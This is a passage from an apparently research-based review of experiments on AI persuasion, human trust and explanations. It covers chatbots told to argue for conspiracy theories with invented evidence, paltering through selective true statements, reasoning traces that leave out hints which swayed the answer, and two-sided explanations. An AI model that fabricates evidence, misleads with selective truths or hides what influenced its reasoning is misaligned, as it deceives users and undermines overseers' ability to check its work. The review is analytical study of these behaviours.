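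Participants' uncertainty may also have reduced the advantage of true arguments over false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. Among people who initially disagreed with the model and were 50% confident, it was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. Most of this difference arose because people with correct answers were much harder to mislead when they were confident. By excluding everyone with a firm opinion, Costello and colleagues left out the people most likely to resist a false argument.

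Jones and colleagues also found, in one experiment, that discussing answers with an AI helped people tell right ones from wrong ones. Some participants only saw which answer the AI favoured, while others discussed it with the AI. On the first four questions, nobody told participants whether the AI had been right. Those who initially disagreed with the AI and only saw its answer adopted that answer 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who discussed it adopted it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The conversation therefore increased acceptance of wrong answers, but increased acceptance of right ones far more. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the questions were mostly puzzles, where a reader can follow the reasoning. Few people can check a claim about a classified document during a chat.

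### Large changes and favourable ratings

The averages in the first experiment hide a difference in the size of individual shifts. Belief moved at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Smaller shifts were more common among people who heard arguments for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, and convinced a smaller number to more or less abandon it.

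They raise the possibility that truth has an advantage in producing large or lasting changes. But, as with the headline ratings, the starting point may explain part of the difference. It averaged about 55, which left less room for a 40-point rise than for a 40-point fall.

Participants preferred the chatbot that argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against it. They also said it gave them more new information (6.15 compared with 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and found it more collaborative. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for the theory and 0.37 after arguments against it. The second experiment produced similar results.

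The preference is understandable, since people had chosen theories they found partly credible, and one chatbot supported those theories while the other argued against them. Supporters of a conspiracy theory can also make more surprising claims than its critics, especially if they are free to invent them. But a company that tuned its chatbot to users' ratings could end up rewarding the version that misled them.

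Belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't come up in the conversations also rose slightly after arguments for the chosen theory and fell slightly after arguments against it. According to the July revision, what people chose to share afterwards did not show the same symmetry as belief. True and false arguments may therefore not spread equally well, even if they affect belief equally.

### The correction

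The researchers had to correct the beliefs they had deliberately induced. After the second rating, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and answered questions to confirm they understood. They then had a second chat, with an AI that had the full transcript of the first and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail. In the first experiment, the same retrained model wrote both the false claims and the corrections.

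After the correction, belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. These figures come from a different statistical model than those in the table, so they don't add up exactly. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the false arguments.

That is true relative to people's first ratings, but the corrected participants still believed their theory more than people who had only heard arguments against it. Those people had ended about 12 or 13 points below where they started, so the remaining gap was about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. The false arguments may have had an effect that the correction didn't remove, or the correction may have been less persuasive because it focused on particular false claims instead of the whole theory. The experiments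 can't separate these explanations, and they don't show how long either change would have lasted.

The correction is also a rough test of people's better-informed judgment, the most demanding of the three standards set out at the beginning. This standard suits conspiracy theories well because some of the theories people chose are unsettled and a few may be partly true. Suppose someone comes to believe in chemical spraying because of a laboratory report, then stops believing when they learn that the chatbot made the report up. By this standard, the chatbot misled them whether or not the theory is true, because their belief depended on a claim they would not have accepted if they had known where it came from.

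But one could reply that the correction was also an attempt to persuade. A model had just talked these people into something, and a second conversation talked them out of it before they had time to check either version. Their final ratings were also lower than their first ones. Withdrawing the false evidence would only have returned them to their first ratings, so the correction did more than that.

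Part of the reversal may also have come from learning about the deception. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they know it is trying to persuade them. Someone who has just read that an AI misled them has good reason to discount everything it told them, even without hearing any correct facts. They may also guess what answer the researchers now expect.

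*Just the Facts* (2026) offers some evidence that debunking works differently. The study varied how a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. A version that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, still lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either. The only version that was clearly less effective had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

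So the facts seem to matter more than the intention behind them. This only partly answers the objection, because the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories also offered invented evidence that looked factual, and people's willingness to respond to evidence led them to believe that too.

A stronger test would reverse the order. Some participants would first hear accurate arguments against their theory. They would then be told that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot would "correct" the true claims with false ones. If their belief rose again just as readily, changing back would show mainly that people believe whoever spoke last. For ethical reasons, the experiment would need to end with a third, truthful conversation. Until someone tries this, the reversal shows only that the new beliefs were easy to dislodge. It doesn't show that people's final view is better informed, because that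 depends on whether the correction was accurate.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment provides better evidence on this point, because it removed most of the false claims before anyone heard them. The effect of the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.8, while the chatbot that argued against them lost almost none of its effect. If both had relied equally on falsehoods, both should have become less persuasive.

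In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was instructed to promote the theory, it didn't try to do so in its first reply. Many of these conversations began in favour of the theory but turned against it as the model brought in accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in this 15%, which lowered the overall result. From these figures, the average rise in the remaining 85% must have been about 8 points.

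The accuracy instruction therefore weakened the arguments themselves by about a third compared with the second experiment. In the January version of the paper, Costello and colleagues describe the reduction as 67%, but the other averages fit only if 67% is the share of the effect that remained. Nearly half of the overall drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue its side.

The model may have declined to promote the least plausible theories, so those it did promote may have been easier to argue for. To account for this, the researchers looked only at theories that the model would have argued either for or against. With accurate claims on both sides, arguments for these theories changed belief by 3.2 points less than arguments against them (p = .038), a modest advantage for the truth.

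*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) instead told a model to use fabricated information, which did not significantly increase its persuasiveness on political issues. The results may differ because real evidence exists on both sides of most political questions, so a persuader has little need to invent any, whereas the case for a secret plot often depends on a document or witness that doesn't exist.

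The instruction is easy to add and didn't make debunking noticeably less effective. Its wording matters, because a prompt that asks for facts may not produce accurate claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites earlier experiments in which a prompt to use facts and evidence made GPT-4o more persuasive but less truthful, with 62% of its claims accurate instead of 78%. The main limitation is that whoever operates the chatbot writes its instructions and could leave this one out. Costello and colleagues present their instruction as a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop a determined propagandist.

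### Misleading people with accurate statements

The model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory even when its claims were about as accurate as those of the debunking chatbot. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could truthfully list every secret a government has kept about an event but leave out the evidence that explains them.

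Their evidence for this is indirect. The fact-checking system scored each claim separately and did not measure what the model had left out. The researchers also point out that belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each experiment. But accurate conversations may have involved theories with more truth in them. A small rise in belief can be reasonable if someone learns real facts that support a theory, so a rise alone doesn't show that anyone was misled.

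In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) studied selection more directly by fixing the facts in advance. For each of 160 invented scenarios, they gave 12 models three facts in favour of a choice and three against it. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an organisation with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health plan. The summaries for organisations with a goal still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral summaries.

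Mainly the order and the wording changed. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and in one summary an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900". Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries with the complete facts. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading in 56% of the pairs that the benchmark scored as most distorted, and in 14% of the least distorted pairs. A model can therefore give a misleading impression while leaving out almost nothing. But the annotators could see all six facts, so the study doesn't show how much such summaries would change the decisions of people who saw only the summary.

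Models that are free to lie seldom mislead people using only true statements. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label 3,563 persuasive conversations and found that only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. Human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so the true figure is uncertain. Selective use of true statements may matter most when instructions or fact-checkers make falsehoods harder to use.

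The correction offers a way to test whether accurate arguments misled people in the third experiment. Belief fell considerably after the correction in that experiment too, although the first chatbot had made few false claims to rebut. People may have been responding to context that the first chatbot had left out, or to the warning they had just read that the AI might have misled them. Researchers could separate these effects by giving one group only the missing context and another only the warning.

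## Model reasoning shown beside science exam answers

Many chatbots now show a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, beside their answers. Unlike the chatbots that argued about conspiracy theories, a model writing a trace usually hasn't been told to defend a side, so the trace might show a reader where the model went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and asked whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were wrong.

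The researchers divided participants into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the model's answers. Depending on the group, the others saw each answer with its full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided argument that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation. To get the one-sided arguments, the researchers gave the model the problem and the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

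### Problems that participants could not check

The problems came from a collection based on India's Joint Entrance Examination, which selects students for engineering colleges. In one, the model had to evaluate an integral and choose among four expressions. Palod and colleagues wanted problems that participants couldn't solve. With easier problems, the researchers couldn't have told whether people caught an error because of the explanation or because of what they already knew. Many people also use chatbots for questions they can't answer themselves.

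This choice limits how much an explanation could help. Few participants could follow the integration in a trace and find a wrong sign, so most could only look for other clues, such as a contradiction, a hesitant passage or a step they half remembered from school. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to how an argument looks more than how well they check it.

Before seeing the model's answer, participants stated whether they knew how to solve the problem, might manage it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Each correct judgment of the model's answer earned 25 cents. Accepting every answer or guessing would have been right half the time, so participants could earn more on average only by telling right answers from wrong ones.

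### What people accepted

The first two columns of the table come from the paper. The other two are calculated from them using the formula for d' from the beginning of the report.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 44% |
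| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 44% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 42% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. This describes the one-sided arguments fairly well, although they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4. It doesn't fit the traces, because people who saw them accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones.

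According to the paper's figures, the two-sided explanation and the summaries each led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though the summaries had smaller effects. The paper nevertheless describes the two-sided explanation as the only version that did both.

The paper's title refers to "false trust", which in its tables means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was slightly lower with every kind of explanation than with none, so the experiment offers little support for the warning that traces and their summaries make errors harder to detect.

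People who read traces and people who read two-sided explanations showed nearly the same discernment, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The groups differed mainly in that trace readers had a lower threshold for accepting an answer. They accepted 64.5% of all the answers they saw, compared with 57.3% for the other group.

Which of the two is better depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time and people kept the same acceptance rates, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues prefer the two-sided version partly because they consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one. That is often reasonable in medicine or engineering, but it is a judgment about which mistake does more harm, and it doesn't show that two-sided explanations made people better at spotting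 errors.

### Which differences could be chance

Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. With samples this small, two acceptance rates near 50% must differ by about 14 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest gap in the column for wrong answers is 11 points, between one-sided arguments and two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations improved on the answer alone by only 7 points, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 180 people per group.

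The evidence for increased acceptance of right answers is stronger. Traces raised acceptance by about 15 points and one-sided arguments by about 14, just enough to be statistically significant if every judgment is treated as independent. But each person judged four right answers, and someone who tends to agree with computers will accept most of them. Half the problems were also the same for everyone, so a single odd problem could affect the results. After accounting for both issues and the number of comparisons in the table, even these two increases are uncertain.

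The same applies to d', where the gap between traces and no explanation is 0.42, with a margin of error of about 0.5. The order of the four kinds of explanation, from 0.39 to 0.57, therefore means very little.

Together, the four groups that saw explanations accepted 52.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. Combining the groups makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the margin of error is still about 11 points. There is no sign that explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, though an increase of several points remains possible.

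Palod and colleagues also grouped the judgments by how well participants said they could solve the problem. When people said they couldn't solve it, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with one-sided arguments, and between 56% and 59% with each other kind of explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation but only 63.6% with traces and 61.5% with two-sided explanations. Perhaps a long explanation makes people doubt what they know. Few participants knew the answers, though, so these last figures are especially uncertain.

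### The explanations people found helpful

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The paper gives only the overall ratings, but readers can reconstruct separate ratings for right and wrong answers from its other percentages.

| | Rated helpful overall | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
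|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 83.0% | 84% | 82% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66% | 62% |
| Full trace | 56.5% | 62% | 51% |

People gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, and the lowest to the traces, the only text the model wrote while working toward its answer. People's sense that they understand the model is evidently a poor guide to whether the explanation is faithful.

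One-sided arguments also seemed about as helpful for wrong answers as for right ones. This is close to the failure that Fok and Weld described, in which explanations for wrong answers look no worse than those for right answers. People found traces less helpful when the answer was wrong, which made traces the closest to a warning, but the 11-point difference could be due to chance.

Among the traces that people rated helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. Among those they rated unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. People rated each trace after deciding whether the answer was correct, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. The difference therefore doesn't establish that a helpful-looking trace makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In Park and colleagues'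 study of moral verdicts, people's trust in the model similarly seemed to depend mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, and people who missed a flaw in the reasoning still reported high trust.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared the formats people liked with those that helped them find errors. Their 50 participants read solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, and some of the solutions contained a planted mistake. The problems involved school arithmetic, logic and facts from supplied texts, so readers could check them. The most popular format, preferred by 26% of participants, stated a plan and then carried it out. With this format, participants located the planted mistake 57.1% of the time and reported a mistake in 19.2% of the sound solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which 22% preferred, they located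 the mistake 95.5% of the time and reported one in 7.7% of the sound solutions.

Each of these percentages is based on only about 25 judgments. The false alarm rates, for instance, are consistent with five cases out of 26 and two out of 26, which is no real difference. The gap in locating mistakes is too large to put down to the small sample so easily, but the planted mistakes differed across formats and may have been easier to see in some.

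### Do reasoning traces report how the model got its answer?

None of this depends on whether the traces were faithful, which Palod and colleagues did not test. Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint as a reason.

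The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of about 10,000 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

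DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the new criterion for an acknowledgment was broader. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring method. When Young used a combination of keyword rules and three other models as judges, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model went from 68.3% to 98.9%. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the details of the test.

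How often models acknowledged a hint that had influenced them also depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9%. They were least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5%). This matters for ordinary users, who are far more likely to mention an expert's view or an earlier answer than to supply a stolen key.

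People who see only the final answer and its justification may learn even less. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A keyword is weaker evidence than an acknowledgment, because a model can mention the professor in its trace only to dismiss the opinion. Still, the difference suggests that the final justification can omit an influence that the trace would have revealed.

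Reasoning traces can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in models' responses to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving different reasons each time. Models trained to write long reasoning were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

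### Which steps of a trace matter

A trace can mention every influence on an answer and still contain many steps that had no effect on it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by cutting the trace off after it, having the model finish the trace 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. A step mattered if adding it changed this count a good deal.

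In a geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two sentences about a possible mistake. The first was about the problem's setup, and the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of one point. The model then found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences sound almost alike, so a reader would have no reason to think that only one of them mattered.

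Steps like the second were fairly rare but more common on harder problems, and nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one. The traces in the exam experiment may therefore have included steps that truly decided the answer. But Du and colleagues used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and mostly switched off their extended reasoning mode, so the pattern may differ in the models people normally use.

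Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the decisive steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model for the task helped mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer.

People seem to find this kind of task just as hard. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On questions where most participants agreed, their shared answer was right only 42% of the time.

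Some of the text comes after the model has settled on its answer. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), these later steps have little effect on the answer. To readers, they can look like careful checking. In the integral problem, for instance, the model reaches the result, matches it to an option, then writes that it must be cautious and confirms its conditions again. If that passage did not affect the answer, it gave readers a reason for confidence without making the answer more reliable.

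Traces can be unreliable partly because of how models are trained. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers often reward a model for a correct final answer and largely ignore what the trace contains. This encourages text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not it is a valid derivation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing.

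Users have little published information to help them judge the reasoning they are shown. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports.

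For someone judging a single exam answer, though, whether they can check the trace matters more than whether it is faithful, as Fok and Weld argued. Even a perfectly faithful trace would have been little help to participants who couldn't evaluate an integral.

### Arguments for both sides

A two-sided explanation is meant to help such readers by pointing out what could be wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this earlier in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it.

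The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) ten paragraphs from Wikipedia for each claim, and it reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Some participants saw its verdict with an explanation, while others saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, with no verdict. The remaining groups saw the Wikipedia paragraphs alone, the paragraphs with the explanation of ChatGPT's verdict, or only the claim.

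The table separates the claims that the one-sided explanation got right from those it got wrong. The d' values are calculated from these averages. Any judgment that matched the one-sided verdict counts as accepting it, even in groups that never saw it.

| | Correct judgments when the verdict was right | Correct judgments when the verdict was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
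| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

People who read wrong one-sided explanations were right less often than people who saw only the claim. Showing arguments for both sides removed this harm, raising accuracy on claims the model had got wrong from 35% to 56%, but it lowered accuracy on claims the model had got right from 87% to 73%. Si and colleagues found both changes statistically significant and describe them as a trade-off.

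The d' values suggest that people who read both sides were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read one, only less inclined to agree with the model's verdict. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in discernment. But the results on the exam problems were similar, with a d' of 0.54 for two-sided explanations and 0.44 for one-sided arguments, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two-sided explanation was the only kind that truly improved discernment.

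At the acceptance rates Si and colleagues found, two-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments than one-sided ones only if the AI is right less than about 60% of the time. The exam problems give a similar threshold of 64%. A model accurate enough for people to want its advice will usually be well above that, so two-sided explanations are mainly useful when accepting an error would be especially harmful.

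*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that the system argue against its own answer only when the user seems to trust it too much. This could keep more of the benefit while casting doubt on fewer right answers, provided the system can tell when trust is excessive.

Participants' comments help explain why the second argument did not add more. In about 42% of cases they compared the two arguments and chose the more convincing one, which works only if the true side is easier to argue. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The argument for it was simply that he was third, and the argument against it was, correctly, that he was fifth, so a reader who didn't know his rank had to choose between two confident statements.

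In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to defend its assigned side or contradicted itself. For example, its argument against the Neptune claim was that the planet has 14 moons, which is more than 13. Participants could notice such failures without knowing any astronomy, so part of the benefit came from the model's weakness. A stronger model might argue the false side more smoothly and remove this clue.

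In the example that Palod and colleagues give, the case against a right answer describes only hypothetical errors: the model might have misapplied a rule, and a wrong sign would have led to another option. Readers could learn something from such text if the case against a wrong answer tended to identify an actual error. The researchers didn't examine whether it did, and participants would have struggled to tell a real error from a hypothetical one.

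People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs in the experiment by Si and colleagues could look for the answer themselves. They were about as accurate overall as those who read the one-sided explanation (73% against 74%), and much less likely to be misled when the model was wrong. But they spent about two and a half minutes on each claim instead of one. People given both the paragraphs and the explanation took slightly longer still, and followed the model's wrong verdicts 57% of the time, compared with 46% for people given only the paragraphs. That difference could be chance, but many people accepted a mistaken summary even with the evidence in front of them.

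## Mazes, visual puzzles and logic questions: when an explanation can be checked

The exam problems in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* were too hard for participants to check, whatever explanation they saw. A large maze, by contrast, is slow to solve but easy to check, because anyone can follow a line drawn through it and see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to find out when people bother to check an AI's answer.

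The five studies had 731 participants. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, only one of which was open. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw the path that supposedly led there. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

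### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed it on mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Someone who receives a recommendation can accept it without effort, which sometimes produces a wrong answer, or make a right answer more likely by working to solve the task alone or check the AI's answer. People weigh that effort against what a right answer is worth to them, not necessarily consciously, and do whatever seems better.

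On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. A highlighted path through a small maze should make no difference, because solving the maze takes about as little effort as following the path. Solving a huge maze takes far longer than following a path, so more people should check the answer when a path is shown. A path that is tedious to read should help less, and people should check more when the reward is larger.

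The researchers used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. They gave the explanation either as a highlighted path or as the same kind of path written as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). In one study, they also varied the bonus for each solved maze, which was either 1 cent or 50 cents. In the table, a positive figure means that people accepted more wrong exits in the condition named first.

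| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: exit alone, against highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: exit alone, against highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard maze: exit alone, against highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium maze: written steps, against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard maze: written steps, against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
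| Hard maze: 1-cent bonus, against 50-cent bonus | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These figures appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, the 1.74 means that on hard mazes the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path as with it. The researchers found the same benefit in the bonus study, which had 114 new participants.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted that the path would reduce overreliance on medium mazes, but the interval for that effect includes zero. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. The estimates rise with difficulty, but the intervals overlap so much that the path may have helped equally on medium and hard mazes. An account is also hard to disprove if its supporters can decide afterwards how hard a task has to be for the effect to appear.

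The written steps provide better evidence. They give the same path as the highlighting but take much more work to follow, and people who had them accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. One weakness is that the researchers recruited the written-steps group later and compared it with the earlier participants, instead of randomly assigning people to written steps or highlighting.

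The researchers then tried to make the AI's mistakes impossible to miss by turning the path blue as soon as it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who worked on hard mazes this way accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people will reject an answer they know to be wrong. The colour change is less useful as a design, because software that can recognise an illegal step could withdraw the answer instead.

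In the last study, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggested exit for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 credits more for highlighted paths than for written steps, and about 17 more for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones. These sums were tiny (19 credits were worth about two cents), but people valued explanations most where, according to the account, explanations save the most effort.

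The main limitation is that the AI was simulated, with a visible flaw in every explanation of a wrong answer and in no explanation of a right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such ideal explanations. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw.

### Answers that a reader can verify

Fok and Weld argued more broadly in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compared useful explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to work out whether a network of points can be coloured with three colours so that no connected points match. But checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

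A highlighted path works the same way if the question is whether a maze has a way out. A legal path proves that one exists, so a person can accept right answers quickly and save their effort for the mazes where the AI went wrong. However, an illegal path doesn't prove that there is no way out.

A small change to the question can remove this benefit. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI must find the nearest one. A path to the recommended exit shows how far away it is, but the reader still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation wouldn't help enough for the person and the AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. They expect that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

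To support the general claim, they listed 29 comparisons from published studies. They marked five of the explanations as enabling verification, and in all five cases people with the AI's help did better than either the AI alone or people alone. They marked the other 24 as not enabling it. In 21 of those, people with the AI's help did not do better than both. In the other three they did, but they did just as well without the explanation.

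The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, using studies whose results had already appeared. The maze experiments fit their account easily. Two experiments with multiple-choice questions about long texts are harder to fit. Both gave people written reasons for the AI's answers, yet Fok and Weld classified the reasons as unverifiable in the first and verifiable in the second. People in the second experiment could question the AI, which may well have made its answers easier to verify. But this means that neither the task nor the form of an explanation determines whether it can be checked, so the classification leaves room for judgment.

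Fok and Weld also judged that the short arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not let people verify answers to law-school admission questions. Those arguments had added almost no benefit beyond the AI's confidence score. A later experiment with the same kind of question had a different result.

### Visual puzzles in three steps

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students in science and technology. Two of them used RAVEN matrices, puzzles that show eight panels of a three-by-three grid and leave the ninth blank. Participants had to work out the rule behind the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options, and they earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

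In the first experiment, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles. They first chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. For half the session, the AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained its choice in a few lines of text. For the other half, it was DCNet, a smaller network trained on these puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected its answer.

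| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose significantly only when people saw the answer, and confidence only when they saw the explanation. But no one had a third step without an explanation, so people may have felt surer simply because they had considered the puzzle three times. Confidence also rose by only a fifth of a point.

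The researchers ended each half of the session once the student had disagreed with the AI four times. In an appendix, they analyse 206 of these disagreements. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong in 98 of them. In those cases, 34% of students' answers were right after they saw the AI's choice, and still 34% after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation lowered accuracy slightly, from 65% to 62%. The results show no sign that the explanation helped students tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, though 27 students are too few to rule this out.

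The AI's answer alone may have done much more harm than the explanation. The overall accuracy figures for the last two steps nearly match those for the 206 disagreements, so they probably describe the same cases. If the 37.0% figure also describes them, about 76 of the students' first answers were right. These must all be among the 98 cases in which the AI was wrong, because the students had disagreed with the AI. After seeing the AI's choice, students were right in only 33 of those 98 cases.

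Students were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they felt sure of their first one. They switched 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 36% at the highest. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, a rough average of 87.9% for DCNet and 62.5% for Claude. This gave students reason to trust Claude, which wrote the explanations, more than its accuracy justified.

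### Written explanations and probabilities compared

In the second experiment, 100 students each solved ten difficult RAVEN puzzles. They were divided into five groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of help. In the third experiment, 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions from the LSAT, the law-school entrance test. In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

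The next table shows the results for the main kinds of help. The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

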